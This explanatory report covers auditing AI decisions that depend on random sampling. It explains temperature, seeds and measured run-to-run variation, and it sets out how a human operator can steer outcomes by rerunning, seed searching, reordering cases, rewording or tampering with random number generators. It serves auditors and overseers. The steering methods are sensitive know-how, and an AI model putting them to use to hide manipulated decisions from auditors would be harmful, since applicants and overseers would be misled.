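# Auditing AI decisions that depend on random sampling

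## What does it mean for an AI decision to depend on sampling?

An AI decision depends on sampling when the system that makes it chooses part of its output at random. The same model with the same settings can then approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current AI agents, usually work this way. They write text in small pieces and pick each piece at random, with some pieces more likely to be picked than others. When an organisation uses such a model to grant benefits, screen job applicants or settle refund claims, its decisions depend partly on chance.

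Decisions that depend on sampling are hard to check afterwards because whoever runs the model can run it again and keep the answer they prefer, which will look like any other. An overseer who wants to know whether someone selected a refusal this way has to understand how the sampling works and who controls it.

### How a language model picks a token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce, typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one.

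*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a small example from customer support. A customer wants a refund, and the model has four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

To pick a token, the program lays the four probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so each token covers a stretch as long as its probability. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose stretch contains u. The stretch from 0 to 0.637 corresponds to looking up the order, so u = 0.62 selects that action. A value of 0.70 would have selected escalating the case.

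The operator can change the lengths of the stretches before the pick. The main control is the temperature T. The program divides every score by T before it applies softmax:

probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ / T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it out. The table takes its probabilities from Hydari and Iqbal's example and adds the token that u = 0.62 would pick at each temperature.

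| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny | u = 0.62 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | Look up order |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | Look up order |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | Escalate |

Two cut-offs remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. In both cases the program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. At temperature 1, a top-p threshold of 0.9 would keep three of the four tokens above and make a denial impossible. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that developers use cut-offs because odd tokens, though individually rare, together come up often enough to produce weird sentences.

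The program can also pick the most probable token every time instead of sampling. This is called greedy decoding, and it is usually what a temperature setting of zero means. Greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text, according to Jurafsky and Martin, and sampling is more common.

Choosing a token thus involves reshaping the probabilities and then drawing from them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, remarks that most accounts don't mention the draw. An auditor needs to consider it, because the temperature and cut-offs are stored in a settings file, but the random numbers used in the draw are lost unless somebody records them or a way to recompute them.

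### Seeds

The random numbers used in sampling can be recomputed because they are rarely physically random. They usually come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that starts from a short number, called the seed, and computes a long sequence that behaves like random draws for practical purposes. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

Hydari and Iqbal prove this one token at a time. They start with two copies of a model that have the same weights (the numbers that training produced), input and settings. If both compute the same probabilities and use the same seed, they get the same u and pick the same token. Their texts are still identical, so the same argument applies to each later token. A short script that accompanies the paper tests this on two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model.

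The argument holds only if both copies compute exactly the same scores, and small rounding differences on a busy server can make the scores differ. It does not depend on how the pick is made. Most modern serving software uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise to the scores and takes the largest, but this step is also deterministic for a given seed (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*).

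### A file with a 30 percent chance

Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to decide cases. A draw is one complete run of the model on one case, including its random choices. The approval probability p is the share of honest draws on a case that would end in approval. Suppose that p = 0.30 for one of the agency's cases.

In the simplest case, the model writes a single token, "approve" or "refuse", and one random number, u, determines which. The agency approves the file if u is below 0.30 and refuses it otherwise. The program draws u = 0.62, so the agency refuses the file. If the program had drawn 0.11, the same applicant with the same papers would have received the benefit.

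The figure of 0.30 depends on the file, the model and the settings. If it holds at temperature 1, the formula above gives about 0.16 at temperature 0.5 and about 0.40 at temperature 2. With greedy decoding, the model would refuse the file every time. An agency that changes the temperature therefore changes the applicant's chances, even if the model and the file stay the same.

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and they sample that passage token by token as well. One different token early on changes the text from which the model computes everything after it, and can lead to a different answer. The approval probability then becomes a sum over every passage the model might have written:

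p = Σ (probability of the passage) × (probability of approval after that passage)

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of a final answer this way. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because there are too many possible outputs. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The practical method is to run the model many times, use a fixed program to reduce each output to one answer, and count how often each answer appears.

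In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and ran each version of the question 100 times. On the eight versions they selected because the answers varied, the model said yes in an average of 46.3 percent of runs. Such counts only estimate the probability of a yes. If a file's probability of approval is p = 0.30, 100 random draws will usually contain between 21 and 39 approvals.

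The probability of the last word does not measure how often fresh draws would end in the same decision. After reasoning that leads to refusal, the word "refuse" may have a probability close to 1 even if 30 percent of fresh draws would end in approval, because most of the randomness came earlier, in the reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues show a model whose favoured answer to a problem was 12 at the start of its reasoning and 18 later on.

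A reasoning model also uses a new random number for every token, so no single number u decides the case. But one seed determines all of these numbers, and about 30 percent of the possible seeds lead to approval. The single number u is still a fair shorthand for their combined effect.

### Who is involved

Four parties are involved in the refused file. The operator is the organisation that uses the model to decide cases, here the benefits agency. The provider runs the model, and may be an outside company or the agency itself. The auditor is anyone who checks the decision afterwards, such as a regulator, a court, an inspector or an appointed expert. The applicant is the person the decision is about, and has only the refusal letter.

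If the operator and the provider are different organisations, the evidence may be split between them. The agency knows what it sent to the model and how often. The provider may hold the rest of what an auditor needs to repeat the computation, which Karvonen and colleagues list as the model and its weights, the numerical precision, the temperature and cut-offs, and the seed.

### Why a random outcome is hard to challenge

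If an automated procedure is public and involves no chance, and all its inputs are known, anyone can check a decision by running the procedure and comparing the results. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, contrasts this with an airport that searches 5 percent of passengers at random. A passenger who is stopped cannot tell whether she was selected at random or an official singled her out.

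In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) describe the general problem: once a procedure involves chance, every result it can produce looks consistent with its design, however unlikely that result is. They give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show from the result that the official cheated, because the coin lands tails one time in 100 anyway. In the benefits file, the odds are much closer. Honest draws refuse it 70 percent of the time and approve it 30 percent of the time, so neither answer gives an auditor any reason for suspicion.

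A corrupt official can pick the value of the coin, or flip many coins and assign the results to cases as he likes. With a computer, he can also rerun the program until it produces the output he wants. Kroll and colleagues stress how fast this is, since a computer can try thousands or millions of values in minutes, while a tumbler of numbered balls yields only a few per hour. Running a large language model takes longer than simulating a coin flip, but with p = 0.30, a handful of runs will usually produce whichever answer he wants.

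Honest operators face this difficulty too. Kroll and colleagues argue that an agency that ran the model once and accepted the result can't prove it did so unless someone designed the system to produce that proof.

Kroll and colleagues also ask overseers to establish why a process needs randomness. In a visa lottery, it allocates a scarce good fairly, and in the selection of tax returns for audit, it stops evaders from predicting who will be audited. Developers adopted sampling in language models because it produces better text. The benefits agency did not intend to hold a lottery and may not know that it is running one. For chance to decide fairly, the process should at least meet Kroll and colleagues' conditions for a lottery: the operator must be unable to control or predict the outcome, and must be bound by the random choice once it is made.

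### Hashes and commitments

Any later check relies on records, and the party under suspicion often keeps them. Kroll and colleagues note that the owner of a log can rewrite it, like any other file, to show events that never happened. Two cryptographic tools make such rewriting detectable.

A hash function computes a short fingerprint of any digital file. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives 256 bits for a file of any size. *Cryptographic Hashes*, a chapter from Berkeley's computer security course CS 161, describes the important properties. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a file that produces it, or find two files that share a hash. If the agency gives an auditor the hash of its case record on Monday, the auditor can tell on Friday whether anyone has altered the record since.

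A hash alone does not hide a secret that can be guessed, because anyone can compute the hashes of "approve" and "refuse" and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this. In a common construction, the agency hashes its secret together with a long random string and publishes the result. Later it reveals the secret and the string, which serves as the opening key, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

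Kroll and colleagues say a commitment works like a document in a sealed envelope, which outsiders cannot read and the agency that sealed it cannot swap. They suggest that a public agency commit to its decision rule before it sees any cases, and to the input and outcome of each case as it decides them. If the agency sealed nonsense or claims to have lost the key, that becomes evident when it has to open the commitment, although nobody learns what it was hiding. A court can then presume the worst about the missing contents.

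Still, a commitment covers only what happens after it is made. The agency could draw four times on the same file, commit to the fourth result and open that commitment faithfully.

### Four questions for the auditor

"Was this decision made properly?" is therefore too coarse a question. An auditor who looks into the refused file has four separate things to find out:

1. Did the provider run the right model, with the input and settings that the agency declared?
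2. Was the randomness honest, or did somebody choose the seed or the random numbers for their effect?
3. Was this the only draw on the file, or did somebody discard others?
4. Is the decision a good one?

A satisfactory answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, some verification methods compare the model's internal calculations with a fingerprint supplied by the provider. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it to get a matching fingerprint, and pass the check. The auditor would then have confirmed which model was used but learned nothing about the sampling. Similarly, all four of the agency's draws could come from the right model with honestly chosen seeds, and selecting among them would still be manipulation.

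Judging whether the decision is good requires a different inquiry. Kroll and colleagues use "procedural regularity" to mean the assurance that an authority applied its announced rules consistently in each case, and they add that this assurance does not make the rules good policy. A single, properly random draw from the right model can still lead to the refusal of a person who is entitled to the benefit. The remedy is to review the file on its merits. Statistical tests, public sources of randomness, replay, cryptographic proofs and complete records can help check only the model, the randomness and the number of draws.

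## How much do decisions change from one draw to the next?

In tests that repeat identical requests, the answers disagree on anywhere from none to about half of the cases, depending on the model, the settings and how close a call each case is. Two judges noticed this variation in 2024 while working on ordinary cases.

### Two judges and a test of 100 questions

In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. Judge Kevin Newsom, who wrote a separate opinion, asked the chatbot Claude what the phrase ordinarily means, then asked again and got a slightly different answer. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, with a new chat every time and the default settings. The 30 answers differed in length and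 in their examples, but all of them described restraint by bodily contact or an object. Newsom concluded that ordinary people's answers would vary in much the same way, and that the "common core" of the answers was what mattered.

Engel and McAdams take a similar view in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*. They ran each prompt 100 times because they consider the spread of replies better evidence of meaning than any single reply. This reasoning suits definitions, which can be worded differently and still mean the same thing, but a verdict is either yes or no. Newsom notes that he did not ask the models for a verdict.

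The other judge, in Saratoga County, New York, was hearing *Matter of Weber*, in which an expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot to check his estimate of a trust's losses but could not recall what he had typed. The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a certain index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The figures are within about 0.3 percent of each other, but the court held that any variation called Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence into question. The judge's query has one correct answer, so at least two of the figures were wrong. With one query per computer, nobody can tell whether the random draw or some other difference between the sessions was responsible.

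Carissa Chen, a doctoral and law student, ran a much larger test, sending 16 commercial models more than 800,000 queries covering 100 questions of legal interpretation. According to Harvard Law School, she found that answers changed over time and when she added an irrelevant remark such as "Red is the best color in the world". Her results combine several causes of variation that an auditor needs to separate.

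A draw effect is a change in the decision between runs of the same model on the same input with the same settings. A wording effect comes from a change in the input, such as a rephrased instruction or an added sentence. A version effect comes from the provider updating or replacing the model. Records that contain the full input and exact model version show what changed in a wording or version effect, but they show what changed in a draw effect only if they also contain the random numbers or the seed.

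### Close legal questions

To isolate the effect of the draw, researchers send an identical request many times. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this on 500 federal appeals in which one of three judges had dissented. They reduced each case to five paragraphs, giving the facts and each side's best arguments, and asked which party should win. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 53 questions (10.6 percent), GPT-4o on 215 (43.0 percent) and Gemini 1.5 on 252 (50.4 percent). Even at temperature 0, rounding differences on the servers can change an answer. OpenAI's o1, which runs only at temperature 1, gave conflicting answers on 14 of 50 questions.

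These rates do not apply to ordinary cases, because the researchers chose cases that had divided real judges and told the summarising model to present both sides with equal strength. Even for these cases, the rates are probably too low, because a model that picks the less favoured party in 5 percent of runs will still pick the same party in all 20 runs about 36 percent of the time.

The three models mostly gave inconsistent answers across draws on different questions. All three were inconsistent on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with 11.5 expected by chance. An auditor therefore cannot tell from reading a file whether it is a close case for a particular model. Reading the model's reasons does not help much either. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

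Different versions of the same case can produce nearly unanimous or split decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o four versions of a war-crimes appeal and ran each with 25 seeds at temperature 0.7. In the two versions where precedent supported the conviction, the model upheld it in 25 and 24 of 25 runs. Where precedent supported reversal, the rate of upholding it was about 22 percentage points lower, or roughly three runs in four. The results did not differ significantly at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.

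### Job applications and medical files

The pass mark also affects how many cases fall close to it. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screen 191 borderline applications, each a résumé paired with a job posting, three times each. In one procedure, a single model call scored the application, which passed if it scored 0.75 or more. In another, an AI agent for the employer exchanged messages with an AI agent for the candidate, and then a fixed rule decided the outcome. The researchers could not fully control the providers' sampling settings. The table shows how many of the 191 applications passed in some runs and failed in others.

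| Procedure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, pass mark 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
| Single call, lower pass mark | 15 | 14 |
| Two agents | 28 | 21 |

For the middle row, Gao and Jiang reused their existing scores and lowered the pass mark to 0.590 for GPT-5.5 and 0.575 for Claude, so that about as many applications passed as with two agents. The scores varied no more than before, but the new pass mark fell among them, so small variations now changed the outcome. Real employers may face many such cases. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) argues that when a firm screens hundreds of thousands of résumés for one posting, many applicants probably cluster near the cutoff.

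Results in medicine range from almost perfect repetition to frequent reversals. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a test in which 14 commercial deployments received the same 70 prompts about device safety documents five times on each of two days. Ten deployments changed at least one assessment within a day. One prompt asked whether a study of blood glucose meters had used enough meters and measurements. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day reached opposite conclusions because they relied on different studies in the same document. The other three runs answered that they could not tell.

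The choice of model can affect consistency more than the temperature does. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, two models predicted the result of a screening test for 2,258 students, with ten runs per student at temperature 0.1. The GPT model gave inconsistent answers for 23.6 percent of the students and the Gemini model for 1.5 percent. On a subset of 400 students with five runs each, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 reduced the GPT model's rate only from 16.5 to 15.5 percent.

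How much decisions change also depends on the instructions and sources a model is given. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares ways of sorting patients by urgency, running each of 50 scenarios ten times. A model that searched the web changed its answer between runs on 13 scenarios, while a system that worked through medical guidelines gave the correct answer in all ten runs on 47.

Some systems hardly vary, including decision models, which return a choice with a probability for each option. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), which ran 1,273 exam questions three times, the least consistent decision model made the same choice every time on 92.3 percent of the questions, and four others did so on all of them. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which asked 50 questions twice, four of five decision models made the same choice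 both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 48.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, also found limited variety. They asked 12 models, in 19 configurations, which of two patients should receive a scarce treatment such as a kidney, and ran ten sessions per condition. Individual models often gave their most common answer in a majority of sessions. But a majority can be as few as six sessions in ten, so up to four patients in ten could get a different result.

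### What an average agreement rate hides

Totals can stay almost constant while individual decisions change. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. It kept 493 records the first time and 509 the second, but its decision changed on 94 records (8.3 percent). Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, it kept 29 in only one of the two runs.

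Even a high overall agreement rate can hide files on which the decision often changes. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of knee surgery patients, each pair of three runs agreed on between 95.1 and 96.6 percent of 408 labels. Suppose the benefits agency gets a similar figure for 1,000 files. The model might always give the same answer on 900 of them and approve each of the other 100 with probability p = 0.30. Two draws on a file disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 for these 100 files and zero for the rest. The agency would measure 95.8 percent agreement overall, although two draws agree only 58 percent of the time on the 100 files.

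The chance of seeing both answers also depends on the number of draws. If each draw gives one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, that chance is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent draws.

| Approval probability | Both answers in 2 draws | In 5 draws | In 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.30 | 42% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 94% | nearly 100% |

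A study with 20 repeats will therefore find more inconsistent cases than one with two, even if the models behave identically. The table also shows how much room an operator has to choose between outcomes on a given file, whatever the average agreement rate across all files.

Larger measurements confirm that variation is concentrated in some kinds of case. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether four small models would refuse 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the result of repeated runs 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. The model's response fell into the same category in all 20 runs for 68 percent of the requests, and fewer than 16 runs agreed for 14.3 percent.

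Most of the unstable requests involved copyright, where it is debatable whether answering does any harm. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3 percent fell below the 16-run threshold, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough. Another AI model classified the responses, and some of the apparent changes are its errors.

Consistency between draws also depends on model size and temperature. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked general-knowledge questions ten times each and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. Llama 3 8B was consistent on 53 percent of questions at temperature 0.3 and 11 percent at temperature 1. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98 and 94 percent at the same temperatures. The small model's overall score hardly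 changed between repeats, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed its inconsistency.

People may also consult these systems mostly about close cases. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman hypothesize that judges will turn to AI when they are unsure, which is when the answer is most likely to be unreliable. They add that an ordinary chat window shows one answer with no sign of the others. If they are right about judges, agreement rates from a general sample of cases would overstate how stable the answers are in actual use.

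### Wording and model versions

A change of wording can alter a decision even when repeated runs agree perfectly. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, answered 30 questions about contracts. The model gave the same answers when the researchers repeated a request exactly, but changing how they set up the request altered 6, 24 and 21 of 90 answers in three comparisons.

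To separate the two effects properly, researchers have to vary the wording and also repeat each wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, did so with models that judge which of two answers is better, and collected over a million judgments. They start from the probability that two judgments of the same item disagree when wording and order of presentation are picked at random each time. They prove that it splits into four parts:

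total disagreement = wording + order + interaction of wording and order + repeated calls

The last part is the draw effect, the probability that two calls with the same wording and the same order disagree. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut this part from 0.354 to 0.006, while the wording part rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

Suppose that, for the benefits file, one wording of the agency's instructions gives the applicant a 30 percent chance of approval at temperature 1, and an equally sensible wording gives 70 percent. If the agency picks between the wordings at random, total disagreement is 0.50, of which 0.42 comes from the draw and 0.08 from the wording. With greedy decoding, the model always refuses under the first wording and always approves under the second. Total disagreement is still 0.50, but all of it now comes from the wording. An agency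 that sets the temperature to zero may therefore get the same answer every time, even though an equally sensible wording would give the opposite answer.

With too few repeats, random variation between draws can look like an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen identical inputs under different labels, with two calls for each. The true wording effect was zero, but the usual estimate was 0.041. Their correction, which compares separate calls with each other, reduced the estimate to about zero. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a loan application that a model decided differently when its English was faultless and when it was full of errors. In a single pair like this, the decisions could differ because of random sampling alone. The average over 2,191 comparisons is better evidence, and it shows a small but statistically clear difference of 0.035 in favour of applicants with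 good English.

Comparing AI models with human experts can show whether a change of wording should have mattered. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), researchers reworded medical cases and kept those on which most physicians still gave the same recommendation. The physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while two AI models lost between 12.5 and 19.5 points. In *Not ready for the bench* (2025), 15 models also gave inconsistent legal judgments on 138 insurance disputes when researchers asked the question in nine different ways.

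Version effects are harder to study from outside, because providers can change a model without notice. In the test of medical device documents, two deployments' assessments varied between the two days but never within a day. This suggests that something about the service had changed, but does not show what. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) points out that a lender's current model can repeat its own credit decisions perfectly and still fail to reproduce the previous version's. An auditor who tests today's model learns today's approval probability, which may differ from the probability on the day of the decision.

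The old version of a model may also no longer be available. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* tested whether a small change in temperature affected its results by rerunning eight model configurations, and the diagnosis was the same in 97.5 percent of comparisons. The test had to leave out the two Claude configurations because the provider had already retired those versions.

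## How can the operator steer a random decision?

An operator can steer a random decision without forging anything. The simplest way is selective rerunning, which means running the model again and keeping the preferred answer. The operator can also pick the random numbers, reword the instructions between runs, or decide how to combine several answers after seeing them. In every case, the right model could have given the same output by chance.

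### Running the model again

The benefits file has an approval probability of p = 0.30. The chance that k independent draws all end in refusal is 0.7ᵏ, so the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. An official who wants a refusal has an easier task, because the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.3ᵏ.

| Draws | At least one approval | At least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
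| 2 | 51% | 91% |
| 3 | 66% | 97% |
| 5 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 97% | nearly 100% |

If the probability of approval is 30 percent, an official who keeps drawing until the wanted answer appears needs 3.3 draws on average for an approval and 1.4 for a refusal. If the probability of approval is 1 percent, ten draws include at least one approval about 10 percent of the time, 100 draws 63 percent and 300 draws 95 percent. Macar and colleagues ran each version of their interview question 100 times, so a workload of this size is not unusual.

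An auditor cannot tell from the approval an official kept that earlier runs ended in refusal. Each draw is independent of the ones before it, so the refusals do not affect the approval's reasoning or wording. The auditor can learn of the discarded runs only from a record that includes them.

If the agency reran every refusal once, it would approve about 510 of 1,000 such files instead of 300, and someone comparing totals might notice. But an official who reruns only one friend's file changes the total by at most one.

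### Searching for a seed

Requiring the agency to log the seed of every draw does not stop this. The official can try seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on with a separate copy of the model until one leads to approval, then enter that seed in the agency's system and run the file once. The log shows a single draw, and an auditor who repeats it with the logged seed gets the logged answer. About 30 percent of seeds lead to approval, so finding one takes about as many tries as rerunning the file would. Kroll and colleagues warn that a decision-maker could generate many sets of random values and pick the set that gives the preferred outcome.

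If the seed is computed from the case data, an official who controls some of that data can still search for a favourable seed. If the seed depends on the case number, the official can register the file under different numbers until one gives the desired result. Kroll and colleagues see a similar weakness in running a visa lottery on anonymous record numbers, because the operators could draw the winning numbers first and assign them to favoured people afterwards. If the seed comes from the clock, the official can wait for a time that gives the desired result. To prevent this, the agency needs a seed that nobody can choose.

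### Changing the order of the cases

An official can also steer the outcome by choosing the order of the files, even if the seed is chosen honestly and no decision is repeated. Suppose the agency uses one seed for a morning's files, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.62, 0.11, 0.85 and 0.27 for the next four. If each file has p = 0.30 and the model's answer is a single token, the agency will approve the second and fourth files. An official who can compute these numbers in advance can get a friend's file approved by putting it second.

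Kroll and colleagues call this "shopping" for random values. They suggest that the decision-maker commit to the order of the cases before anyone chooses the seed, or follow a prescribed order. Without such a rule, the chance that a batch of n files contains at least one winning position is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 97 percent for ten files. The approval rate does not change, because two of the four files would have won anyway. The favoured applicant takes the place of the one who would otherwise have been second.

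With a reasoning model, each file's answer depends on hundreds or thousands of random numbers, so the official cannot predict the outcome by looking at the list. To find a position that works for his friend, he has to run the friend's file privately with the numbers for each position, so shopping once again requires hidden runs.

### Changing the wording or the settings

The official can change the wording or the temperature between runs instead of repeating an identical request. In the earlier example, one wording of the agency's instructions gave the applicant a 30 percent chance of approval, and an equally sensible one gave 70 percent. If the official tries the first wording and, after a refusal, switches to the second, the chance of approval is 1 − 0.7 × 0.3, or 79 percent. Two runs with the first wording would give only 51 percent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 has a smaller effect,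 lifting the chance on a single draw from 30 to about 40 percent.

These changes can work even where rerunning the same request fails. With greedy decoding or a fixed seed, an identical request gives the same answer every time, apart from rounding differences, but a reworded request may give a different one. The official also would not violate a ban on running the same request twice, since each of his requests is different. He can usually give a respectable reason for the second run, such as a clearer instruction or a newer version of the model.

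### Deciding afterwards how to combine the draws

Some operators may run the model several times to make the decision less dependent on chance. They then need a rule for combining the answers into one decision, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. The table shows the chance of approval for the benefits file with three draws.

| Rule | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Approve if any draw approves | 66% |
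| Approve if at least two draws approve | 22% |
| Approve only if all three approve | 3% |

An agency could defend any of these rules. The first gives applicants the benefit of the doubt, the second follows the majority, and the third protects public money. But three draws on this file disagree 63 percent of the time, and an official who picks the rule after seeing them disagree can justify either decision. He can reach an approval in 66 percent of cases and a refusal in 97 percent, the same figures as for selective rerunning with three draws. Here, though, he can log all three draws and still steer the decision, as long as nobody wrote down the rule beforehand.

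Leaving the number of draws open has a similar effect. Suppose the agency announces that it follows the majority but lets the official decide when to stop drawing. If each draw has probability p of approval and he stops as soon as approvals outnumber refusals, his chance of ever reaching that point is p / (1 − p), or 43 percent for p = 0.30. That is about twice the chance of a majority for approval with exactly three draws. If he wants a majority of refusals instead, he is certain to get one eventually.

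### Second runs for some applicants

An agency can also treat people unequally by giving only some of them a second run. Suppose it reruns the file of anyone who phones to complain about a refusal. An applicant with p = 0.30 who would phone after a refusal then has a 51 percent chance of approval overall, while an identical applicant who would not phone has a 30 percent chance.

An operator can steer a random decision without bad intent. A conscientious caseworker might rerun the model whenever its answer surprises her and accept the second answer, whatever it is, believing that she is catching errors. Suppose two applicants' files each have a 0.30 probability of approval, but she expects the first applicant to qualify and the second not to.

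- For the first applicant, she accepts an approval and reruns a refusal. The chance of approval is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51.
- For the second, she accepts a refusal and reruns an approval. Approval now requires two approvals in a row, with a chance of 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

The operator never runs a file more than twice, yet one applicant is more than five times as likely to be approved as the other. If her expectations depend on a person's name, accent or neighbourhood, the decisions do too. If she reruns only one surprising answer in five, the gap shrinks but remains, with approval chances of 34 and 26 percent.

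Software can do the same thing without a caseworker. Suppose a program automatically repeats any run whose output lacks a required field, and refusals lack that field more often than approvals. The program will then discard a larger share of refusals than of approvals, although its developer only wanted tidy output.

### Tampering with the generator

The methods so far leave the random number generator unchanged. Someone with access to the software can also alter the generator so that its numbers are predictable or favour certain results. In the single-token case, a person who controls u can choose the decision.

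Machine-learning software offers little protection against this. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines how popular open-source frameworks generate random numbers. It reports no agreement on how to set seeds, and some insecure practices, such as taking the seed from a fixed piece of text or the system clock. Developers often do not test the numbers statistically. The paper distinguishes attackers who exploit such weaknesses from attackers who plant their own by compromising a software library that others install.

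In an earlier experiment, described in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked a method that certifies how much disturbance an image classifier or similar model can tolerate. The method adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the model's answer changes. With a tiny, hidden change to the random number generator, they made the certified tolerance wrong by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at their default settings.

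Neither team attacked token sampling. Their results concern training, privacy and robustness, so they do not measure how easily someone could steer a language model's decisions this way. But sampling uses the same kind of generator, and an auditor has no more reason to trust it there. Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, that finds insecure random functions in a library and replaces them while the program runs. It helps an operator who fears outside attackers, but the operator can switch it off, so it does little for an applicant who distrusts the operator.

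### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton rigged lotteries in several US states by altering the software that picked the numbers. He had helped write that software at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplies number-picking computers to lotteries across the country. In 2017 he admitted that he had installed code that made the numbers predictable on certain days, according to the Associated Press in *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*. He passed the numbers to his brother, a friend and others, who bought tickets.

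The criminal complaint *State of Wisconsin v. Eddie R. Tipton* (2016), from the Wisconsin Department of Justice, describes how investigators established that the state's lottery machines had been rigged. A consultant found that a file on the machines differed from the version that the lottery association would have submitted for outside verification. On most days the altered file did not change the normal random process, but on a few dates it computed the numbers from facts that an insider could know in advance. Wisconsin had held four drawings on such dates. When the consultant recreated their conditions on the original machines, he got the exact winning numbers, including those for a $2 million jackpot in December 2007.

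The outside verification had therefore covered software that the machines were not running. Kroll, writing alone in 2016, notes that an organisation can publish all of its code without proving that a given random decision came from it. Tipton's friend told investigators that Tipton had said the altered file had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A simple checksum detects accidental damage, but someone who alters a file deliberately can often match it. The cryptographic hashes described earlier resist such matching.

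Iowa officials grew suspicious because of how people tried to claim a $16.5 million Hot Lotto ticket, not because of the winning numbers. They never paid the prize. In June 2017, Iowa's Supreme Court overturned Tipton's 2015 conviction over that ticket, as the Associated Press reported in *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed* (2017), so older accounts that cite the conviction are out of date. His guilt rests on the plea deal that replaced that conviction, and a judge sentenced him that August to up to 25 years in prison.

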